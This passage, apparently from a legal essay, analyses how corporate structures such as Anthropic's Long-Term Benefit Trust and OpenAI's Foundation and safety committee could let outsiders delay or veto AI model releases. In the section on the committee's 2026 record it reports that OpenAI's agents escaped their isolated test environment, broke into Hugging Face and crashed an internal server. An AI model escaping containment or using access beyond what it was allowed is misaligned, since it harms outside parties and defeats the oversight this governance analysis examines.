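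Two other features are at least as valuable to the review panel. An LLC agreement can give enforceable rights to people who are not parties to it, and it can require an outsider's approval for any amendment. The five experts could therefore hold a veto over releases, sue in their own names and block repeal without owning any of the company. They could also owe no duty to the investors. The agreement would still have to cover mergers, because a merger could otherwise replace its terms.

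Investors and employees of large technology companies usually expect corporate stock rather than LLC interests, and an LLC that listed its shares would usually lose the tax treatment that makes the form attractive. A developer could instead keep a listed corporation at the top, put its models in an LLC subsidiary, and write the panel's veto into the subsidiary's agreement. But the parent's directors would have approved that agreement, and a stockholder could accuse them of giving away their power over the company's most important asset. The company would then face the same problem as in *Abercrombie*, unless the parent's charter authorised the arrangement.

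### Nevada and Texas

Nevada law gives the board full control of a corporation's affairs, subject to the statute and the company's articles, which correspond to a Delaware charter. A Nevada developer could therefore use much the same clause. Its directors would be harder to sue for damages, since a stockholder generally has to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. They may also consider the interests of society without turning the company into a benefit corporation. These rules protect directors who want to remove the panel as much as those who obey it.

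Texas is less convenient for a listed company. It lets all the shareholders of a corporation agree to restrict or abolish the board, but the agreement ends when the shares are listed on a national exchange. A 2025 law also lets listed Texas companies require stockholders to own up to 3 per cent of the shares before they bring a derivative suit. At Anthropic's value in early December 2026, 3 per cent would be about $49 billion of stock. A safety-minded stockholder would have little chance of enforcing anything through a derivative suit, so the panel would need rights it could enforce itself.

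### Why investors might refuse

The expected cost of a veto may be smaller than it seems. If investors see a one in ten chance each year that the panel will hold back a model for the whole year, the expected loss is $800 million of revenue, or about 1.2 per cent of yearly sales at a company the size of Anthropic. Some investors might accept that for a lower risk of a ruinous accident.

Investors would find the loss of control harder to price. They cannot replace the experts, who might refuse one model after another. A class vote makes this worse, because a mistake in the clause could be corrected only if the panel agreed. Many funds also hold shares in several AI companies and would lose money if customers moved to a competitor in which the funds own less.

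Investors bought their shares without this veto in place, so a board that proposes it is asking them to give up some of the control they already have. Employees who own stock may object too. The directors must also believe the amendment is advisable, and some may owe their seats to the investors who oppose it.

Giant Food and U.S. Steel both adopted their arrangements because someone with bargaining power insisted. The Cohens would not settle the ownership dispute without a tie-breaker, and the government could have blocked Nippon's purchase of U.S. Steel. A developer's founders have similar power before they sell the first shares, when new investors can factor the veto into the price. After a stock-market listing, the panel's supporters would probably need a regulator, an indispensable supplier or a founder with most of the votes to demand the veto.

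## Anthropic's trust and its power to choose directors

Anthropic's founders wrote an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, into the company's charter years before they sold shares to the public. Unlike the review panel, the trust elects and removes directors, who decide which models to release. This arrangement is much more secure legally than a veto, but the trustees cannot directly stop a release.

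### How the founders set up the trust

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the documents for a 2021 investment round. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to test the idea and turn the committee into a trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design as outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

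Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, like the one that funds Meta's Oversight Board, and its purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Stockholders' interests are part of that purpose, so a trustee who ignored the financial cost of withholding a model would be neglecting part of the job.

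Five trustees vote. A Delaware trust company serves beside them with a few administrative powers, mainly to keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust
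- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US

Trustees choose their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year, so the other trustees can drop a colleague when a term ends. Later trustees include the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led California's working group on advanced AI models.

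The trustees act through a single share of Class T stock, which they vote as a unit. It pays them nothing and they cannot sell it. The charter gives the share's holder the power to elect and remove certain directors. In 2023 the holder could elect one director out of five, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

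### Why electing directors avoids the delegation problem

The statute and *Lehrman v. Cohen* already allow a share like Class T, so the trust doesn't depend on the arguments that the review panel would need under Section 141(a). Anthropic's board still makes every decision that the statute assigns to it. Anthropic called the trust "a different kind of stockholder" and expected the board to keep making "the decisions of consequence".

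The trust's weakness is that the directors its trustees elect still owe the usual duties and must balance the PBC's three interests for themselves. The trustees can ask candidates how they think about catastrophic risk and elect the ones whose answers they like. They can also replace a director whose judgment they no longer trust. But under *Abercrombie* they should not ask for a promise to vote against a particular model, and a standing agreement to dismiss anyone who ignored their instructions would also be risky.

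The trustees cannot dismiss managers either. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)" (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reads the 2026 prospectus the same way. A board majority can dismiss the chief executive, so trustees who wanted a new one would first have to elect enough directors who agreed.

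The trust's designers expected it to have most of its effect long before any dispute over a release. As an example, Anthropic said the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against foreign governments, instead of putting the race to market first. Directors who take that seriously can change how the company pays its managers and what evidence managers must bring to the board, without any order from the trustees.

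### Notice, information and consultation

The Class T share also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organisation. Anthropic calls these terms "protective provisions", a phrase that startup investors normally use for veto rights. The trustees can object to an action, but the board may still take it.

As Morley and colleagues describe it, the trustees' right to notice covers actions by the board. If officers release a model on their own authority, the company could argue that it owed the trustees no notice, even if the model was above its danger threshold. A developer that copied the arrangement should require notice before any release of a model above the threshold, whoever approves it, and specify how many days' notice the trustees must get.

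The trustees' right to information is broader. Under a separate agreement, they can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Those exceptions would rarely cover safety tests on a new model, so the trustees should be able to see the evidence the review panel would need.

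Most of the duty to consult falls on the trustees, who must consult the company on certain key matters, including the choice of new trustees. Morley and colleagues mention no duty on the company to consult the trustees before it releases a model.

### Who holds the votes after the listing

Anthropic ended its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026, with a market value of $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion in a private share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic's stock has five classes, according to the prospectus.

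| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, one share | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| T | The trust, one share | Elects and removes Class T directors, and generally nothing else | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters | No |
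| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The seven founders control Founder LLC, and each founder still at the company has one vote in it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* explains that a majority of them directs the Class F share, so four founders can decide how to cast its 50.1 per cent of the votes. That percentage stays the same if the company issues more stock. Each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. Together, the seven have about 61 per cent of the votes.

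According to thezvi, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, and these shares expire when the Class F share does. They matter mainly because they affect whether the trust survives.

According to La Nación, the trust directly elects three of the board's seven directors. The other voting stockholders elect three more, and the founders have the majority needed to decide who wins. The trust nominates the seventh director, who breaks the tie if the other six are evenly split. But nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Press reports often describe the arrangement more simply, saying that the trust elects four directors.

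Because the trust can elect a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore lets a founder sit on the committee that can block the trust's fourth choice.

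The trust has so far appointed directors including Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave trust-appointed directors a majority, by Anthropic's count. He and Christopher Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Because both are directors, the board could give the committee the power to approve releases, but a board majority could take that power back.

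Unlike the trustees, these directors can own stock. Hastings has rights to 9,410 shares, worth about $1.1 million at the closing price on 3 December, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Such holdings do not normally disqualify a PBC director, but they mean the board does not share the trustees' financial independence.

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide the board into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. This makes a takeover harder, but it could also weaken the trust. Delaware law normally allows directors on a staggered board to be removed only for cause, such as serious misconduct, and disagreement over a model would not normally qualify. The charter can allow removal without cause. If it does not, the trust's power to remove directors will be much weaker.

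### How the trust can lose its power

The designers wanted the trust to survive pressure from investors, but also wanted a way to change it if it worked badly. Morley and colleagues list three ways the original terms allowed major changes to the trust. The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees. The required supermajority grew over time, on the theory that the company would have less need to experiment as its technology became more powerful.

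Press accounts differ on how large that last vote must be. One put it at 85 per cent of the voting power, while NPR reported after the listing that dissolving the trust would take all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders.

The second account is the better guide to the current terms. It is more recent, and it fits thezvi's conclusion from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An 85 per cent rule fits the older design, which had no Founder LLC and used a rising supermajority of stockholders as the safeguard. The two figures probably describe the terms before and after Anthropic reorganised its stock for the listing.

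The change gives each founder more power. Just before the offering, each owned about 3.6 per cent of the Class A stock. If every share had one vote, five founders acting together could have blocked a vote that needed 85 per cent, but four could not. Under the terms that NPR reported, a single founder can block the trust's dissolution, however many ordinary investors want it.

The second condition may be much easier to meet, depending on which votes count towards the majority. If the Class F share counts as it does on general matters, the founders have a majority on their own and the condition has no effect. If only other shares count, the founders need support from other shareholders. The Class E shares give employees votes on limited matters, and thezvi's reading implies that this is one of them. Employees who have pledged stock to charity may be more loyal to the mission than a hedge fund.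 But they also work for the founders, and their chosen charities would receive more if the stock rose.

How the dissolution takes effect matters almost as much as who votes for it. If it required an ordinary charter amendment, the board would have to propose the change, and directors elected by the trust could refuse. The trust, as the only Class T stockholder, could also demand a separate vote. A failsafe that works without the trustees has to avoid both obstacles. One way is to write the share's terms so that its powers lapse, or it passes to a new holder, as soon as the required vote takes place, with no need to amend the charter.

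Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Class T share disappears or passes to someone who is not bound by the company's mission. According to The Standard, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. They would therefore still have a duty to balance the three interests, but trustees could no longer remove them for doing it badly.

### If the trustees oppose a release

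Suppose Anthropic faces the same dispute, with its trustees in place of the review panel and 2 billion dollars a quarter again at stake. The board favours the release, but the trustees believe it is too dangerous.

The trustees must first find out about the decision in time. If the company gives them notice, they can ask for the test results and take their objections to the directors and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They could remind him of his promise on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The promise gives them a good argument, but it doesn't give the trust a right to an injunction.

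If persuasion fails, the trustees can use the Class T share to remove directors. Voting a single share does not require a large meeting, and if the charter allows written consents, the trustees could remove three directors the same day they agreed to.

Replacing the directors would take longer. A qualified director has to understand the company, accept the legal risk and have no serious conflicts of interest, and few such people can start immediately. The trustees should not remove anyone until the successors are ready, because if they removed three of the seven directors, the remaining four would still form a quorum, and three of those four could approve the release. A list of vetted candidates who had agreed to serve at short notice would save the trustees weeks.

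Even then, the trustees might lose. If they replace three supporters of the release with three opponents, the seventh director decides the vote. If that director shares the trustees' doubts, the new majority can stop the release and dismiss the chief executive if he resists. If the seventh director favours the release, the board approves it by four votes to three, and the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to replace him or her, which the founders could refuse. Gadinis had this difficulty in mind when he told La Nación that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

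The new directors would have to study the test results, hear the managers' case and consider all three interests, rather than simply carry out the trustees' wishes. A director who voted against the release without reading anything would be easier to sue, because Section 365(b) protects only informed decisions. A few days of serious work should be enough, and the board could postpone the release meanwhile.

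The company might release the model before the new directors arrived. The directors could still withdraw a model that customers use through the company's servers, which makes the trust's power somewhat more useful than an injunction that comes too late. They could do nothing about copies that people had already downloaded.

One possible response is for the founders to act together and start dissolving the trust as soon as the trustees make their opposition known. Unless the charter allows written consents, that would probably take weeks, so the trustees would do better to prepare their candidates quietly and act quickly. But all the founders would have to agree, so one who privately shared the trustees' fears could prevent the dissolution by doing nothing.

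The Court of Chancery would hear any dispute over who was validly on the board, and Section 225 provides a fast procedure for such cases. The trust could bring the case itself because it is a stockholder. It would ask the court only to recognize an election under the charter, which the court does routinely, while the review panel would have to persuade a judge to enforce an unusual veto.

The founders or investors might also sue the trustees, arguing that they had ignored the financial side of their purpose. The trust agreement allows the company to enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The trustees would have a reasonable defence if they had weighed the lost revenue against the danger and kept a record of it. Morley and colleagues do not include people whom the model might harm among those who can enforce the trust, so the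 threat of a lawsuit pushes the trustees mostly towards releasing the model.

Ordinary investors have less power than the founders, but they can sell their shares. Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for its public benefit, and that the interests of the trust and the founders might differ from theirs, according to NDTV Profit and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. A fall in the share price would matter to the founders. At the closing price on 3 December, Dario Amodei's holding after the offering was worth about $29 billion, including options and stock he had yet to receive. The founders have committed to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, so much of any loss would fall on the causes they support, which gives them a respectable reason to want the release.

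The trustees could also resign publicly. That would not stop the model, but regulators and customers would notice, and the founders might delay it rather than have to explain the resignations.

### The case for the trust

The trust's designers argue that directors answer only to stockholders, most of whom want profits. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves when they negotiate with the company, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer and may suffer most if a model causes a disaster. PBC status alone does not make directors answer to the public, so Anthropic gave some of a stockholder's powers to people with no money at stake.

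Morley and colleagues add that safety and commercial success go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in the technology. On this view, a body that could halt any release would endanger the mission as well as investors. Trustees who choose directors, by contrast, can influence the company's direction while leaving decisions to people who know the business.

Stability was a large part of the appeal. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, supported the experiment but told TheWrap that she could see the same thing happening there.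 Since the listing, the trust cannot be certain of a board majority without the founders' cooperation, which makes Israel's answer more plausible but also makes the trust less useful in an emergency.

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". That uncertainty is a reason to have some way to correct mistakes, but it does not settle who should be able to use it. The terms reported after the listing give the decisive role to the founders, who are among the people the trust should restrain.

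### Doubts about its strength

Zach Stein-Perlman, an early critic, suspected that the trust might be powerless because Anthropic had said only that "sufficiently large" supermajorities could override it. He obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the size of the votes needed to change the trust was the only moderately important new information in it. He wrote that finding nothing worse was "a small positive update", but that all his concerns remained in some form.

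His caution was reasonable. The trust agreement and the contracts between the trust and the company matter as much as the charter, and a reader who has seen only the charter cannot rule out a weakness in the others. For example, a voting agreement could oblige the holder of the Class T share to vote as somebody else directed. The published descriptions give no sign of one, but an outsider would want to see the documents before relying on the trust.

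Before the listing, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston asked whether the trust really elected a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027, and answered "Kinda." The seventh seat is another reason for doubt. Anthropic can fairly reply that the trust nominated a majority of the directors ahead of schedule. But choosing a director together with a founder-controlled committee gives the trust less power than choosing one alone, and the difference will matter most when the trustees and the founders disagree.

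thezvi goes further and expects the founders to run Anthropic through the Class F share for as long as it exists, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The appointments give him some support. The trustees chose a media executive and a pharmaceutical executive as directors, and the recent trustees are best known for their work in economics and law.

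The reply to this criticism is that a board needs people who can run a serious institution and say no to its managers. Anthropic noted when Narasimhan joined the board that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. He has worked for years in an industry where a company cannot sell a product until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe. That experience is relevant to releasing a hazardous model, but it does not teach a director to judge whether the engineers have tested the model properly. The trustees could answer the criticism by using one of their three secure seats for a specialist in AI safety.

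Fried and Reiter, by contrast, liked Anthropic's trust because a large enough majority of stockholders could remove its trustees. If NPR's account is right, the listing weakens that advantage, because investors who think the trustees have become reckless now need every founder's agreement to remove them. The public benefits from this change only if at least one founder is willing to defend the trust.

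The other problem is delay. The Los Angeles Times reported that METR, the evaluator with staff inside the company, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the trustees need two months to recruit directors and persuade a majority, Anthropic may train and release another model in the meantime. The trustees could reduce the delay by asking the directors now, before any release is in dispute, to require the safety and risk committee's approval for every model above the threshold. The seven directors could adopt that rule by majority vote. It would bind the managers, but a later majority of the board could repeal it.

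## OpenAI's foundation, its safety committee and the two attorneys general

At OpenAI, a nonprofit chooses every director of the company, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. Among the large AI developers, this is the closest arrangement to the review panel's veto. Anthropic's trustees, by comparison, can choose directors but cannot stop a release. OpenAI's arrangement survives largely because two state attorneys general, who could have objected to the company's 2025 reorganisation, used that position to bargain.

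### How the nonprofit stayed in control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a PBC in which the nonprofit would own a large stake without controlling it. Fried and Reiter trace the plan at least partly to SoftBank, an investor that had made new funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring into a for-profit corporation with no cap on profits.

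Under Delaware law, the state's Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her financial adviser was Moelis & Company, the bank whose founder's approval rights had been litigated that year. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also had a say because the nonprofit holds charitable assets there. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) told his office that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

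The reorganisation closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The Foundation's powers are spread across OpenAI Group's charter, a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), and the statement in which Jennings agreed not to object. The table's charter references come from Fried and Reiter. Its references to Jennings's statement come from *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the outcome with the original plan. It was published by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and advocates who had opposed that plan.

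| Power or promise | OpenAI's own documents | California memorandum | Delaware statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | Charter, Articles IV.2(b) and V.3 | Paragraph 2 | Paragraph 1 |
| The Foundation must approve changes to the mission, major sales and new voting stock | Charter, Article IV.2(c) | Paragraph 7 | Paragraph 5 |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Charter, Article III | Paragraph 8 | Paragraph 6 |
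| The safety committee approves safety actions and can halt releases | Unpublished contract and board consent | Paragraphs 9 and 11 | Paragraphs 7 and 9 |
| A second Foundation director leaves the company's board | OpenAI's website | Paragraph 14 | Paragraph 12 |
| The state gets regular meetings and notice of major changes | None | Paragraphs 18 and 19 | Paragraphs 16 and 17 |

### What the Class N shares control

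The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N. Even one Class N share gives it a majority of the votes in every election of directors, so its power does not shrink as the company sells more stock. Anthropic's Class T share works similarly but secures only three of seven board seats without the founders' help.

Other stockholders cannot elect directors, but they can remove some. As Fried and Reiter read the charter, holders of two thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation then picks the replacements. If votes are proportional to the stakes at closing, a removal needs two thirds of the other 74 per cent, or about 49.3 per cent of the company. Everyone except Microsoft and the Foundation holds 47 per cent, so Microsoft could stop any removal by not voting. Not For Private Gain warns that stockholders could use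 this power against directors who put the mission first, while Fried and Reiter think it will have little effect, and the arithmetic supports their view.

The Foundation's approval rights mostly protect the company's structure. Without the Foundation's written approval, the company cannot amend its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N stock or create other stock that votes on directors. It also cannot change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N stock for harm, "including by way of merger or otherwise". Similar wording protected the preferred stockholders in the *Avatex* case.

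Releasing a model is not on the list. If the Foundation had only its Class N stock, it would have to replace directors to stop a release, as Anthropic's trustees would.

The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock, a decision that paragraph 2 of the California memorandum leaves to it. Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice to the state before the Foundation consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens Class N, but it does not mention surrendering the shares. A surrender would probably count as a change of control, since the Foundation would lose its power over the company's whole board, but listing it explicitly would have been safer.

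### The committee's veto

The Safety and Security Committee holds the power over releases. Peters reported for The Verge that in September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee that could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

Under paragraph 9 of the California memorandum, the committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. The two organisations promised to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. On paper, the committee's authority is wider than that of the review panel, which has no power over a model below the danger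 threshold.

The contract also has a good chance of surviving a challenge under Section 141(a), because the Foundation is a stockholder and can rely on Section 122(18). The Foundation gave up much in return, including its right to all profits above the old cap. A challenger could argue that it signed as a supervising charity rather than as a stockholder, but it controls the company largely through its stock.

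The terms are harder to judge because OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Almost any release of an advanced model raises safety issues, but a narrow definition might leave out a partnership, a price cut that multiplies the number of users, or the use of a model inside the company.

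The parties can change the contract together, a weakness it shares with Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement on the AGI panel. The memorandum requires OpenAI to send California any material amendment "promptly", which could mean after signing. The state is entitled to advance notice of a material change in the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the state's consent.

### Considering only the mission

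Article III of the charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors and officers who comply with this rule are not liable for doing so.

That is in tension with the balancing duty in PBC law, and it is uncertain whether a charter can exclude stockholders' financial interests from the balancing for a whole category of decisions.

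The argument that the charter can put safety ahead of profit starts from Section 365(a), which sets no minimum weight for any of the three interests directors must balance. Directors could conclude, model by model, that safety outweighs profit every time, and Section 365(b) would protect them if they were informed and disinterested. On this view, the charter simply states the same conclusion in advance, where anyone buying the stock can read it. The drafters seem to have had this argument in mind, because the clause applies to directors "having considered the appropriate balance". *Jones Apparel* also supports the argument, since it lets a charter vary the statute unless the change breaks a mandatory rule.

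Critics of the reorganisation had asked for such a provision. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general in May 2025 that directors of the new company would have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter changed their default obligations. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* also argued that OpenAI had to write the mission's priority into the charter. Both assumed that a charter could do this, and Fried and Reiter take the resulting clause at face value. The point remains unsettled because no court has ruled on it.

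A stockholder challenging the clause would start with the statute's wording. Section 365(a) requires directors to manage the company in a manner that balances three interests, and a rule that forbids them to consider one of the three is hard to describe as balancing. The section does not add "unless the charter provides otherwise". Section 365(c), on directors' liability, does let the charter change the default, so the legislature knew how to allow an exception. Balancing is also what distinguishes a PBC from other corporations, which makes it a strong candidate for a mandatory rule. The California memorandum describes the clause as consistent with Section 141(a), but this does not answer the objection, because Section 141(a) concerns who manages the company rather than what they must take into account.

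The first reading seems somewhat more likely to succeed. A judge would be reluctant to strike down a clause that two attorneys general negotiated and every investor accepted, especially when directors could lawfully reach the same results without it. But the other reading is strong enough that a careful board would take it into account. Directors who never mention money follow the charter but may violate the statute, while directors who study the lost revenue before each release follow the statute but may violate the charter. A board could reduce both risks by adopting a general resolution that weighs all three interests and explains why safety comes first, and then deciding each release on the mission alone.

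### What the mission permits

Even a valid rule leaves the directors wide discretion. Suppose OpenAI's board wants to release a hazardous model that would bring in $2 billion of revenue a quarter. The directors may not cite the stockholders' gain, but they may cite new medicines, better cyber defence, or the danger that a less careful rival will take the lead. They may also argue that the revenue pays for research that serves humanity, which would make money a factor in the decision again. The charter's wording does not clearly exclude that argument.

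The wording of the mission makes such arguments easier. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the mission statement on its tax forms six times in nine years of filings, and that the latest version dropped every reference to safety. The charter still mentions safe development, but only as something the company "may" support. However, the attorneys general had OpenAI adopt a separate, older statement of principles, called the OpenAI Charter, to guide how it carries out the mission. That document commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain points out that this commitment would be legally binding on the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

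If directors broke the rule and released a model for profit, stockholders could sue only if they met the minimum holding in Section 367, which is 2 per cent while the company is unlisted. The Foundation holds far more than that, but whether it would sue depends on who sits on its board.

### How far the committee is an outside body

Most of the Foundation's directors are also the company's directors. After the reorganisation, OpenAI's website listed eight Foundation directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. All but Kolter also joined the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance".

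The committee has four members, according to the news agency UNB. In 2024 they were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If the membership has not changed, all except Kolter also sit on the company board whose decisions the committee reviews. Those three could vote for a release as directors and then outvote him on the committee. The committee is therefore an outside body only in that it belongs to another organisation and its chair has no vote at the company. By contrast, none of the review panel's five experts is a director.

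The directors' legal duties do change when they act as the Foundation's board. They then owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, and the memorandum requires yearly training on the difference. But few people can approve a release and then judge it afresh the same day, and Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that even conscientious directors could do so consistently.

One advantage Kolter has over the review panel is his access to information. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors receive, plus any further information they get on AI safety. The review panel would have to negotiate for that access. The company could hardly prepare a major release without Kolter hearing about it.

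OpenAI promised that at least one more Foundation director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the reorganisation, by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not yet named anyone. The two directors it had added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The report predates the deadline, so it shows slow progress rather than a breach. Meeting the deadline might not change the committee, because the promise does not require the second Foundation-only director to join it. If that director replaced one of the other three members, the committee could split two against two.

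Critics had doubted the Foundation's independence from the start. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman in 2023 is an obvious counterexample, but Fried and Reiter recount that about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors gave way within days. Although the nonprofit could legally dismiss him, it could not run the company without the staff. A committee that halted an important model might face the same threat.

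The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them supervise the company. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee lacks engineers, the Foundation's board could probably have demanded them.

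### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain reports that, according to Kolter, the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back.

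According to the testimony, the committee has delayed models, which is more than the outside bodies at other developers can point to. But the company apparently agreed each time, so the delays don't show what would happen in a real conflict. The testimony also leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and why.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The safety committee exists to review such decisions, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said that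 the committee will oversee the investigation.

On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on its new model, Astra, where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on larger runs, one of which restarted on 28 August. It presents these as the company's own decisions and does not mention the committee. That fits the company's safety rules. As the commentator Alex Goryachev explains, they leave decisions to leadership and give the committee an oversight role.

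OpenAI said on 1 September that it was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. The committee may have pressed for any of these steps in private, but there is no public evidence that it ordered one. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes hold a model back, but not that the committee can make them do so.

Most of the August measures also concerned training. Paragraph 11 expressly covers halting a release, but whether the committee can stop a training run depends on how broadly one reads "mitigation measures" and on the unpublished contract.

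### What the attorneys general add

The two attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promises about governance. At most companies, nobody with a public duty has that power. Unlike stockholders or the former Ben & Jerry's directors, the attorneys general don't need shares or the company's permission to act.

The two attorneys general also receive information regularly. Under the California memorandum, members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the state's lawyers twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine any transaction that requires the 21 days' notice. The company must also publish a report on its mission every year, which is more than PBC law requires. Delaware has similar commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in governance.

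The notice period is useful because a state could ask a judge to stop a change before it takes effect, but it does not apply to model releases. If the committee wrongly approved a dangerous model, or the company ignored a refusal, the attorneys general might first learn of it from news reports.

Paragraph 24 of the California memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta could ask that court to order OpenAI to keep a specific promise, such as appointing the second separate director. He could also use his general powers over charitable assets, which the memorandum preserves. But the memorandum sets no fines and gives him no power to halt a model himself. His agreement is with the nonprofit Foundation, so he would normally have to make it use its powers over the company. Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. The review panel would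 need much the same protection, which very few private contracts offer.

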